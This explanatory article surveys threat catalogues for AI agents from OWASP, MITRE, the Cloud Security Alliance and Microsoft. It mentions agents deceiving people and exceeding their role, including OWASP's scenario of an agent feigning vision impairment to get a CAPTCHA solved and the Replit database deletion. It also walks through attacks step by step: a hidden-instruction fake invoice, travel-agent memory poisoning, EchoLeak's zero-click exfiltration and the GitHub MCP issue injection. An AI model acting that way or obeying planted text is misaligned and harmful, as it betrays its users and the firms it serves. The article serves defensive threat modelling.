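# Catalogues of attacks on AI agents: what industry groups have recorded and how defenders use it

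## AI agents, the attacks on them and the groups that list them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other software, with limited human direction. Agents write code, answer customers and handle office work, so their owners give them permission to do things like open mailboxes, change records and spend money. Anyone who can influence an agent can use those permissions. Since 2025 several industry groups have published threat catalogues for agents, which are numbered lists of the ways agents can be attacked or fail, usually with countermeasures. The main publishers are OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security; MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation; the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association; and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses.

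### The parts of an agent

Suppose a firm gives its employees an assistant that reads email and files expenses, and an employee asks it to claim the travel costs for May. The assistant's software combines that request, the firm's standing instructions and a description of each available tool into one block of text. It passes this text to a language model, a system that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The model responds with a request to search the mailbox for receipts. The model cannot search the mailbox itself, so the software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues the longer text, perhaps with a request to open a hotel bill for €180 and then to create a claim for that sum. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request.

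OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) treats three capabilities as typical of agents: planning and tool use, which this loop involves, and memory. Short-term memory holds the steps and results of the current session. Long-term memory persists between sessions, so the assistant might store a note that taxi fares belong to a certain project's budget and retrieve it in June. In some agents, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model only fills in details, while in others the model's output determines every step.

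The assistant also needs credentials, in this case a token that opens the employee's mailbox and an account in the expenses system. OWASP calls accounts that belong to programs "non-human identities" and warns that they may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. These accounts also tend to have too much access. If the firm sets up one account that can file claims for a whole department, the assistant can do so even when it is working for a single employee. Restricting each tool separately is not enough either, because an agent can use several in sequence. It could leak data by searching the mailbox and then sending an email, even if both actions are permitted.

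Larger systems divide the work among several agents, often with one coordinating the rest. The expenses assistant could pass its claims to a finance agent that approves small sums. The finance agent's model would then receive the assistant's message as part of its input text, including any mistake or planted instruction in it.

Developers once had to write a separate connection between each agent and each tool. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that originated at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The MCP project compares the standard to a USB-C port. The agent acts as a client, each tool or data source sits behind a server, and any client can connect to any server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported that, after one year, the standard had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads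 of its developer kits. This convenience creates a security risk because a server's replies, and its descriptions of its own tools, become part of the text the model reads, regardless of who wrote them.

### How text becomes action

Now suppose a stranger emails the employee a fake hotel bill. The stranger has hidden instructions below the total, in white text on a white background, to change the account that receives the employee's reimbursements and to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The mailbox tool returns the full text of the bill, the program adds it to the model's input, and the model may respond with tool requests that follow the hidden instructions. The program holds valid credentials and runs those requests. The attack requires no stolen password, and every component works as its developers built it.

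Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although it comes from someone with no right to instruct it. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document, web page, email or tool output. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes systems in which a trusted prompt, written by the system's designers, and untrusted data from outside go into the same model input. Nothing in that input forces the model to follow only the trusted prompt.

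*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications built for the study. An attacker can put instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, send them by email, or persuade a user to paste them in. A short first instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In tests of the Bing sidebar, text on an open page could steer the model even when the user could not see it. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and noted that an email assistant could spread an injection like a computer worm because it both reads and sends messages. Their experiments showed that the attacks were feasible but did not measure how often anyone carried them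 out.

Older software has also confused data with instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database separately so that it can never run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such cure is in sight for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no internal distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train models to give priority to their owners' instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan it for attacks. He thinks these measures make an attack harder but cannot rule it out. The possible damage therefore depends on the tools the model can use, and he advises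 designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. The same fake bill that would make a chatbot without tools give a wrong summary could make the expenses assistant redirect money.

He suggests that an older idea, the confused deputy, is a better guide than SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program with more privileges than the person who tricks it into using them. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, took the name from a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler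 had permission to write there.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the "capability", a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Customers could then pass the compiler only files they had the right to change. The expenses assistant also has two sources of authority, the employee and the firm, and it reads text from strangers as well. But David C considers language models "inherently confusable", which means that designers must limit what a confused model can do. He cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's text. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the expenses assistant unable to file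 anything, since hotel bills come from outsiders. A useful agent often has to combine text from outsiders with authority from the people it works for, and most catalogue entries concern that combination.

### What the catalogues count

Different compilers may count threats, vulnerabilities or risks. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation through an information system, and a vulnerability as a weakness that such a threat could exploit or trigger. A weakness in a particular piece of software often receives a number in the public CVE system. NIST defines risk by combining the harm an event would do with the likelihood that it will happen, so one threat can pose a grave risk to one firm and hardly any to another.

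MITRE catalogues techniques. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes a tactic (the attacker's goal in taking an action) from a technique (how the attacker pursues that goal) and a procedure (a specific implementation observed in a real attack). Microsoft catalogues failure modes, which are ways a system can go wrong, with or without an attacker. These include safety failures, such as an agent serving some users worse than others without being instructed to. OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to it. Under these definitions, a researcher who hijacks an agent in a laboratory has produced at most a hazard.

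The fake hotel bill could give rise to an entry of each kind:

| Unit | What an entry might record |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider plants instructions in an email that the assistant will process |
| Vulnerability | The expenses system accepts a new bank account without the employee's approval |
| Risk | Diverted payments, with high likelihood because anyone can send the employee an email, and high cost because the account covers a department |
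| Technique | Indirect prompt injection by email |
| Failure mode | The assistant changes bank details that nobody authorised it to change |
| Incident | On 3 June the firm paid €4,000 into a stranger's account |

A catalogue of forty techniques is therefore not evidence of more danger than a catalogue of ten risks. The units named in the titles also sometimes overlap. Memory poisoning, which means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores, is on both OWASP's list of seventeen threats to agents and its list of the ten most serious risks for agentic applications.

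### Where the lists came from

Catalogues of cyberattacks existed before AI agents. MITRE began one called ATT&CK in 2013 to document how skilled, persistent intruders behave inside Windows networks. Its staff draw the entries mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, and update it twice a year. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported a survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security firm McAfee, which found that more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security work by October 2020.

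In the same month Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from eleven other organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which arranged attacks on machine-learning systems in the layout that ATT&CK users already knew. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) justified the effort with a small survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure such systems. The interviews also showed that security analysts generally saw these attacks as a problem for the future, so Microsoft and MITRE filled the matrix with attacks they had checked against systems in commercial use. The concerns at the time were poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes. The matrix has since grown into MITRE ATLAS, which now also covers attacks on agents.

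Microsoft published a list of failure modes in machine learning in 2019, before the matrix. In April 2025, its AI Red Team published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents. The team started with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, then revised the list with colleagues across the company and outside developers it interviewed.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, had long published a "Top 10" of common web security weaknesses before it turned to language models. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Steve Wilson recalls that the first list for language models began in the spring of 2023, when he collected research papers, summarised them with ChatGPT, and had it draft a top ten in the style of the web list. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, and a formal project followed in May 2023. By early 2024, OWASP counted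 more than 600 contributing experts, all of them volunteers. The project opened an Agentic Security Initiative in December 2024, and in March 2025 OWASP (2025) announced the project's new name, the GenAI Security Project. The initiative produced both of OWASP's agent lists. The separate list for language models has reached a 2026 edition.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit body, took another approach with MAESTRO, a method for examining an agent layer by layer (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*). Users apply it to derive the threats to their own system. In March 2026, the alliance launched a separate foundation for AI security, whose first mission is the control of autonomous agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

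These groups draw on many of the same people. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) names the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft, NIST and several banks among those OWASP consulted on its ten risks. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sits on the expert board that reviews the OWASP initiative's work. So when two catalogues contain the same entry, the second does not always independently confirm the first.

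OWASP writes its agent guidance for people who build and defend agents, including developers, architects, test engineers and security staff. They use it mainly for threat modelling, which means working out before deployment what could go wrong in a system and what to do about it. A designer of the expenses assistant could check whether each entry in a catalogue applies to the mailbox, the stored notes or the payment account. Microsoft recommends its taxonomy to engineers for threat modelling, to security teams for realistic attacks to try before launch and ideas for detection afterwards, and to risk managers as an overview. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes security teams whose developers already had agents in production, with access to databases and email, but no threat models for them. If these teams are typical, many firms have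 yet to do any of this work.

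## OWASP's list of seventeen threats to agents

OWASP's first guide to agent security, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, came out in February 2025 with fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1 added T16 and T17 in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as the first taxonomy of its kind, and OWASP's later work on agents refers to it. Each entry has a description, some countermeasures and between two and six attack scenarios, most of them hypothetical.

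### From the parts of an agent to the threats

OWASP begins with a reference architecture, a diagram of the parts of a typical agent. It shows the model, tools and memory that the expenses assistant has, plus a vector database, which stores passages and retrieves them by similarity of meaning. Many agents search such a database and add the results to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A second diagram covers systems of several agents.

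OWASP then considers what an attacker could do at each part. Someone who can write to the storage can plant false entries. Someone who can influence the model's input can cause a harmful tool call, and if one of the tools runs code, the attacker may be able to run code too. Other threats arise from how the parts work together. For example, a long chain of automatic steps is hard to reconstruct from logs, and a person who approves an agent's work can check only a limited amount of it.

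Security teams already had methods for analysing threats, such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts them into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP did not build its list on any such method, partly because a formal method can deter newcomers, though it advises teams to choose one that suits them. The list leaves out threats that OWASP's other guides cover, including ordinary web flaws and most weaknesses of vector databases. A team that checked its agent against only the seventeen threats could miss a login page open to SQL injection.

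The list draws on work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academic researchers and security companies. In a July post about tools that use the list, OWASP (2025) wrote that every threat had a sample implementation in its public code repository. Version 1.1 of the list, published five months later, still describes the samples as work in progress. The samples are agents that OWASP's contributors made vulnerable on purpose. Attacking them can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds against agents in normal use.

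### Six questions about an agent

OWASP arranges the threats under six questions to help a team find those that apply to its own agent. Answering "yes" to a question leads the team to a group of threats.

| Question | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations |
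| Does it act through tools or other systems? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 protocol abuse, T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to do its work? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers, T15 manipulation of users |
| Does it work with other agents? | T12 poisoned communication, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on groups of agents |

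The answer to at least the first five questions is yes for an assistant like the one that files expenses, so the path works better as a checklist than as a way to rule threats out. The groups also overlap, because an attack often passes through several of them. For example, two of OWASP's scenarios for tool misuse begin with poisoned memory or a poisoned database.

### Threats to planning

Goal manipulation (T6) is possible because an agent's plan is text. An attacker who controls any part of the model's input, such as an email or a tool's output, can add a goal of their own, and the model's next step may serve it. That step becomes part of the input for the following step, so the altered plan can persist even if the attacker does nothing more.

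In what OWASP calls gradual plan injection, the attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time. Each looks like a reasonable continuation of the plan, but together they move the agent away from its original task. OWASP also describes a faster attack on an office copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar. The user asks for a summary of recent email, and one message contains instructions to search for sensitive data and put it into a link. The data leaks when the user clicks the link.

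OWASP recommends that developers check the agent's plan against its original objective and have another model flag large deviations. A sudden switch from summarising email to searching for confidential files should be easy to notice. Gradual injection is harder to catch because no single change is large. The checking model is also vulnerable to prompt injection if it reads the same planted text.

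Misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) covers agents that take harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of a goal. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent pretends to have a vision impairment so that it can hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of websites. OWASP's summary table describes behaviour that arises without direct malicious input, but the longer description also includes attackers who use prompt injection, which makes the threat hard to separate from T6.

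Repudiation and untraceability (T8) means nobody can establish afterwards what an agent did or why. An attacker might exploit weak logging in a financial system so that its records omit unauthorised payments. OWASP's main remedy is a complete, cryptographically signed log, which lets investigators detect later changes.

### Threats to memory

Memory poisoning (T1) separates the moment of attack from the moment of harm. OWASP's main scenario involves an agent that books travel and remembers what it has learned from earlier conversations:

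1. The attacker tells the agent, in conversation after conversation, that chartered flights are free.
2. The agent stores this false pricing rule in its long-term memory.
3. Someone later asks for a chartered flight, and the agent retrieves the rule as relevant background.
4. The rule enters the model's input alongside genuine company information, and the agent registers the flight as free.
5. The booking goes through without a payment check.

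By the last step, the attacker's original messages may no longer be in the input, so a filter that checks the current request for suspicious text would find only an ordinary booking. The damage also spreads if several users or agents share one memory. In an example from OWASP, an attacker corrupts the refund policy stored in a customer-service system, and other agents that consult the same record then issue incorrect refunds.

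Attackers can also exploit the limits of an agent's short-term memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so an attacker can split an attempt to gain administrator rights across several sessions to ensure that the agent never processes the whole attempt at once.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reviews two studies that demonstrated parts of this attack. AgentPoison showed that a poisoned memory can control an agent's actions, and Zombie Agents showed that malicious web pages can lead an agent with web search to store instructions that change its later behaviour. The review found little work devoted to defences, and none that had tested poisoning through untrusted tool results against state-of-the-art agents. OWASP's countermeasures for memory are therefore mostly sensible engineering advice whose effect nobody has measured well.

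That advice includes checking new entries before they enter memory, recording where each one came from, keeping users' sessions apart and deleting old entries. Developers should also keep snapshots so that they can restore an earlier state. A simpler measure would also work for the travel agent. If the booking system took prices only from the fare database, the false rule would not affect what customers pay.

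*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OWASP and Microsoft treat persistent memory poisoning as a separate class because it links an agent's reasoning, actions and long-term state. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP initiative, also points to industry practice, where developers increasingly adapt agents by letting them accumulate memories instead of retraining the model. Risks that were once part of a controlled training process then move into the running system, where outsiders have more chances to interfere.

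A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. In a cascading hallucination attack (T5), the false statement enters memory, tool calls or messages to other agents, and later steps build on it. In OWASP's example, a false treatment guideline in a medical system leads to worse and worse recommendations. OWASP suggests checking generated claims against other sources before using them in important decisions, but concedes that such checks are hard to scale.

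### Threats to tools and the systems behind them

In tool misuse (T2), the agent does harm with tools it is permitted to use. OWASP gives the example of an agent that books seats, in a scenario it calls "parameter pollution". The agent's model turns a customer's message into a structured request, with fields such as the date and the number of seats. An attacker works out how to influence those fields and gets the system to reserve 500 seats instead of one. The tool carries out the request because the format is correct and the agent is allowed to make bookings. The company loses money on seats it could have sold to others.

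The system doesn't check whether the values make sense. OWASP recommends validating requests before tools run them, limiting how often an agent can call a tool and setting clear boundaries on what it may do. A fixed maximum of, say, nine seats per booking would stop this attack even if the attacker fully controlled the model's output.

Limits of that kind are less useful when the harm comes from combining permitted tools. In OWASP's copilot example, the assistant searches the user's data and puts what it finds into a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker. A firm that blocked outgoing email but allowed calendar invitations would still be exposed.

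Privilege compromise (T3), unlike tool misuse, gives the attacker permissions that the agent should not have. In OWASP's scenario of "dynamic permission escalation", the attacker presents a request as troubleshooting, and the agent invokes temporary administrator rights to deal with it. A configuration mistake lets the attacker keep those rights after the task ends and use them to extract sensitive data. In a related scenario, an attack moves from a personnel system to the finance system because the agent has access to both without proper restrictions.

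The obvious countermeasure is to make temporary rights expire automatically, in a part of the system that the model cannot influence. OWASP also advises developers to grant access only when a task requires it, to watch for unusual role changes and to stop agents from passing privileges to each other outside approved workflows.

It treats the confused deputy as part of the same problem. Its example is an agent that can query a database and runs a query for someone who has no right to the data. OWASP recommends checking whether the user who submitted the prompt has authority for the requested action. This works against a dishonest user but not always against indirect prompt injection. In the fake hotel bill example, the user is a real employee who is allowed to change their own bank details, so the request would pass the check.

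Resource overload (T4) exhausts an agent's computing power, memory or paid access to outside services. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly waits for user input, an agent can start further tasks and call on other agents, so one request may create a lot of work. OWASP recommends setting quotas and rate limits, and automatically suspending processes that exceed them.

Unexpected code execution (T11), which OWASP labels "RCE" for remote code execution, affects agents that write and run programs. An attacker might get an agent that manages servers to write a configuration script with hidden commands that extract passwords and turn off logging. OWASP mainly recommends running generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to sensitive systems, and having a person review any code that needs special privileges.

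Version 1.1 added two threats to this group. Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse (T16) covers flaws in the protocols that agents use to connect to tools and to each other, such as MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A). In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits a missing check in the consent procedure to make the system delete data without the user's approval. In another, an agent leaks data because it relies on a false description of what a shared tool does. OWASP recommends strong authentication, narrow limits on what one agent can delegate to another, and validation of everything that arrives through the protocol, including tool descriptions.

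Supply chain compromise (T17) covers harmful or outdated components, such as models, libraries, plugins and prompt templates. OWASP illustrates it with incidents involving Amazon Q and Replit, although its account of the Replit case involves no compromised component. The countermeasures come largely from conventional software security. Developers digitally sign components, keep a machine-readable inventory of each agent's components and test how the agent behaves when one of them is malicious.

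### Identities, people and other agents

Identity spoofing and impersonation (T9) covers attackers who pose as a user, an agent or an outside service. Companies now give some agents their own formal, long-lasting accounts, such as a Microsoft Entra Agent ID. OWASP describes an attacker who finds an access token for such an account in badly configured cloud storage. The attacker can then use the company's services without talking to the agent, bypassing the safeguards in its conversations. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token works.

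Many firms rely on human approval as their last safeguard. OWASP's entry on overwhelmed human reviewers (T10) covers attacks that exploit the limits of people's attention and judgement, so that approvals become hasty or poorly informed. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions, reviewing high-risk ones first, sharing the work among reviewers and giving them short, clear explanations. However, if low-risk decisions are automated, no reviewer would see an attack that passes as low-risk.

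In human manipulation (T15), the attacker uses a compromised agent to mislead its user. In OWASP's example, a business assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the assistant and makes the transfer, so a rule that only humans may send money would not prevent the loss.

The remaining threats require several agents. Agent communication poisoning (T12) introduces false information into messages between agents. It resembles memory poisoning but targets information in transit. Encrypting and authenticating messages stops outsiders from altering them, but does not help when a genuine agent passes on a false statement.

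Rogue agents (T13) are malicious or compromised agents inside a larger system. One might pose as the agent that approves payments, or place an "infectious backdoor" in its output that other agents take in and pass on. OWASP acknowledges that there is not yet a cryptographic way to prove that a language model is the one it should be. It therefore relies on controlled hosting, regular testing, and monitoring of each agent's inputs and outputs.

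Human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14) exploit trust between agents. An attacker could pass a request back and forth between two agents until each treats it as already checked by the other and the system grants extra access. OWASP recommends having agents authenticate each other and dividing tasks so that no chain of agents can accumulate privileges.

### The playbooks and a worked example

OWASP groups its countermeasures into six playbooks, which roughly match the six questions. The playbooks cover an agent's reasoning, memory, tools and supply chain, identity and privileges, human oversight, and communication between agents. Each has proactive measures to prevent an attack, reactive measures to respond to one, and detective measures to monitor the system.

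Under the memory playbook, for example, developers guard against poisoning by scanning proposed entries, restricting lasting memory to trusted sources and requiring outside validation before an agent saves anything across sessions. If something looks wrong, they recheck suspect entries and restore an earlier snapshot. They also track how stored knowledge changes and watch for unusual access patterns.

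The labels do not always fit the measures under them. The tools playbook lists user approval for financial actions as a reactive measure, although asking for approval before a payment is preventive. Some of the advice is also vague. "Probabilistic truth-checking" of new memories, for instance, comes without an explanation of how to calculate the probability or what threshold to use. A team can use the playbooks as a list of options but has to work out the design and cost of each one itself.

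Version 1.1 contains example threat models for an office copilot, a home security system and a company's process for reimbursing employee expenses. In the last, an agent extracts information from claims, processes the attached documents and routes them through the finance department's workflow. OWASP finds nine of the seventeen threats in this system.

One threat is memory poisoning, in which an attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent claims. The agent flags them at first, but it adapts to past claims and eventually approves the fraudulent ones as normal. Another is tool misuse, in which an attacker submits a malformed invoice that passes the format check. The agent then exports customer records and emails them to an outside address, and nothing stops the email because the system treats its mail function as trusted.

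The example lists a risk and an attack for each threat but no countermeasure, so a team has to use the threat's number to find the right playbook. For the invoice attack, that is the playbook on tools, whose preventive measures include limiting which tools the agent can run. An agent that reimburses employees has no evident need for customer records, so removing its access to them would stop this version of the attack. If the agent did need the records for another task, short-term access rights and rate limits would reduce the damage.

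Under the same playbook, the team would log every tool call and look for chains of commands that get around security rules, such as an export followed by an email to an unfamiliar domain. For the fraudulent claims, the memory playbook suggests recording the source of each learned pattern and checking it before it becomes permanent. The team could also keep the approval rules outside the agent's memory, so repeated submissions could not change them.

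### MAESTRO and the second set of numbers

The name of MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's layer-by-layer method, stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang argues that older methods such as STRIDE provide a useful foundation but do not account for unpredictable agents, attacks on machine learning or interactions between agents. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers:

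1. Foundation models, which are the language models themselves.
2. Data operations, including databases and retrieval.
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers build agents with.
4. Deployment infrastructure, such as servers and cloud services.
5. Evaluation and observability, which covers tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and each other.

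An analyst using MAESTRO looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross several layers. The method covers threats outside OWASP's original fifteen, such as false reviews that promote a malicious agent in a marketplace, or tampering with the benchmarks developers use to evaluate agents. It also includes conventional attacks on cloud infrastructure, which OWASP's list leaves to other guides.

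OWASP combined the two approaches in April 2025 in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies the list to systems of several agents. *Overview*, the introduction to a public playbook based on that guide, presents MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's list. The playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* keeps T1 to T15 and adds thirty threats, numbered T16 to T47, with T26 and T27 reserved for future use.

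*Case Studies*, from the same playbook, applies the method to an expense reimbursement agent much like OWASP's own example. Several results involve no attacker. Two identical claims may receive different decisions because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. The agent may also apply an old expenses policy because nobody updated the database after the rules changed. The most dangerous pattern, according to the analysis, is a chain across three layers in which the model outputs a rule that doesn't exist, the database returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim.

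In this extended list, T16 is inconsistent decisions and T17 is outdated policies. When OWASP published version 1.1 in December 2025, it gave T16 to protocol abuse and T17 to supply chain compromise. A finding labelled "T17" could therefore mean that an agent has a malicious plugin or that it follows an outdated travel policy, which need different remedies.

*Threat Taxonomy* warns that its extra numbers are not part of OWASP's official list and asks people to name the playbook when they use them. The numbers still appear elsewhere. Wallarm's *Comprehensive MCP Security Checklist*, for example, lists T3 alongside T45 (insufficient isolation of an MCP server's permissions). Security reports can avoid confusion by giving each threat's full name and the version of the list.

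Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose further additions in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They describe seventeen classes of threat and judge that the guide missed ten of them and covered the other seven only in part. In one, a task changes slightly each time an agent passes it on, until the last agent does something that nobody asked for. Security measures can also cause failures, such as when a filter that cleans up messages removes context and causes a database to return the wrong data. An attacker could also split a forbidden task among several agents so that each part looks acceptable.

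Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt reason from what could happen as well as from recorded incidents. This helps defenders prepare for new kinds of attack, but it also means they can't tell from a longer list which threats deserve attention first.

Practitioners can use OWASP's list and MAESTRO together. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* uses OWASP's threat numbers to identify the type of threat, MAESTRO's layers to check which component it affects, and OWASP's playbooks to choose a fix.

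### Are these threats specific to agents?

An InfoQ article, summarised in Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI*, objected that most of the original fifteen threats also occur in chatbots and other systems built on language models. OWASP had already documented them in its Top 10 for those applications. The article identified tool misuse as the major new threat, because an attacker who can send arbitrary content to an agent's tools can also exploit any vulnerability in those tools.

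OWASP partly accepts this. It describes its entries as either new threats or agentic variations of existing ones, and it links many of them to the corresponding item in the older list. But it argues that agents can spread the harm further. An injected instruction can redirect a plan that continues for many steps. A chatbot that invents a refund rule misleads one customer, but an agent that stores the rule may apply it to later customers and pass it to other agents.

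The argument is strongest for memory poisoning, which requires storage that lasts beyond a session, and for the threats that depend on several agents. It also matters in practice, because a developer can correct a chatbot's bad answer by producing a better one, but may have to restore a poisoned agent's memory, cancel its transactions and replace its credentials.

It is weaker for some other entries. Poor logging, stolen credentials and excessive permissions were common problems long before language models. In the expense example, the attacker gains administrator rights through a weak check on user roles, an ordinary access-control flaw. An agent may make the flaw easier to exploit or more harmful, but the fix is the same as in any other program.

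OWASP originally left supply chain attacks out of its list of agent threats, saying that the existing entry in its Top 10 for language-model applications already covered them. Version 1.1 lists them separately as T17 because agents run for long periods, keep state and act on their components' output without waiting for a person. The earlier explanation of why no new entry was necessary is still in the text, a few pages before T17.

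## OWASP's ten most serious risks for agentic applications

OWASP published its "Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026" on 9 December 2025 and updated its list of seventeen threats to match. OWASP (2025) offers the shorter list as a starting point for teams that have to decide what to protect first. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative.

### What the ten entries cover

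Most of the entries merge or widen the earlier threats. The matches in the table are based on a comparison of OWASP's definitions, and a few threats could reasonably be matched to other entries. The last column gives the event that OWASP named for each entry when it launched the list.

| Entry | What it covers | Closest earlier threats | Event named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | T6 goal manipulation | EchoLeak |
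| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with legitimate tools | T2 tool misuse, T4 resource overload | Amazon Q extension |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or leaks access it should not have | T3 privilege compromise, T9 identity spoofing, T14 human attacks on groups of agents | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, plugin, prompt template or outside agent is malicious or compromised | T17 supply chain compromise | GitHub MCP exploit |
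| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 unexpected code execution | AutoGPT attack |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory or retrieved documents affects later behaviour | T1 memory poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | T12 poisoned communication, T16 protocol abuse | None |
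| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | T5 cascading hallucinations | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve or reveal something because they trust the agent too much | T10 overwhelmed reviewers, T15 manipulation of users | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role while it still looks legitimate | T7 misaligned behaviour, T13 rogue agents | Replit database deletion |

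T8, untraceable actions, has no obvious place in the table. It relates to observability, which means that the owner can follow what an agent is doing and reconstruct it afterwards. HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from bots, identifies observability and least agency as the list's two opening principles.

ASI06 is broader than the threat it replaces because it covers poisoned vector databases as well as the agent's own memory. OWASP's earlier list left those databases to its guide for language models. Including both makes sense for a defender, because a false refund rule does the same damage whether the agent retrieves it from its notes or from a company handbook.

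Other entries merge problems that need different remedies. ASI09 covers both a reviewer who faces thousands of approval requests and a user who believes one persuasive explanation. The reviewer needs fewer requests, while the user needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. ASI10 covers an agent that leaves its intended scope, which Fidelis Security notes can start with a compromise or emerge on its own. An investigator has to find out which happened, because removing an intruder won't fix an agent that was never compromised.

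### Attacks that researchers demonstrated

Four of the six events in the table are demonstrations by security researchers. Each shows that an attack worked against a particular product, though no criminal is known to have used it.

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email, files and chats. OWASP's *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, a public tracker, dates it to June 2025 and credits the discovery to the company Aim Security. The flaw's number is CVE-2025-32711. All the attacker had to control was one email to someone at the target company:

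1. The email contained instructions worded as if they were for its human reader, which helped them pass Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant background.
3. Following the planted instructions, the model picked out confidential information from the rest of its input and wrote it into the web address of an image.
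4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address and the information in it to the attacker.

Copilot's page accepted images only from approved addresses, but Aim Security found a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that would forward the request. The employee did not need to open the email or click on anything, so researchers call this a "zero-click" attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

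Sotiropoulos describes a simpler variant in which the user asks Copilot to summarize an email thread. One message in the thread contains an instruction to reply with the full conversation and its earlier attachments. He points out that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's permissions, so an access check would not have caught the leak.

The GitHub MCP exploit used a similar method against programmers. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report, on most public ones. In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, demonstrated the exploit by placing instructions in an issue on a public repository. The repository's owner had connected an agent to GitHub through its official MCP server and asked it to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, collected information from the owner's private repositories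 and published it in a proposed change to the public one. This information included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

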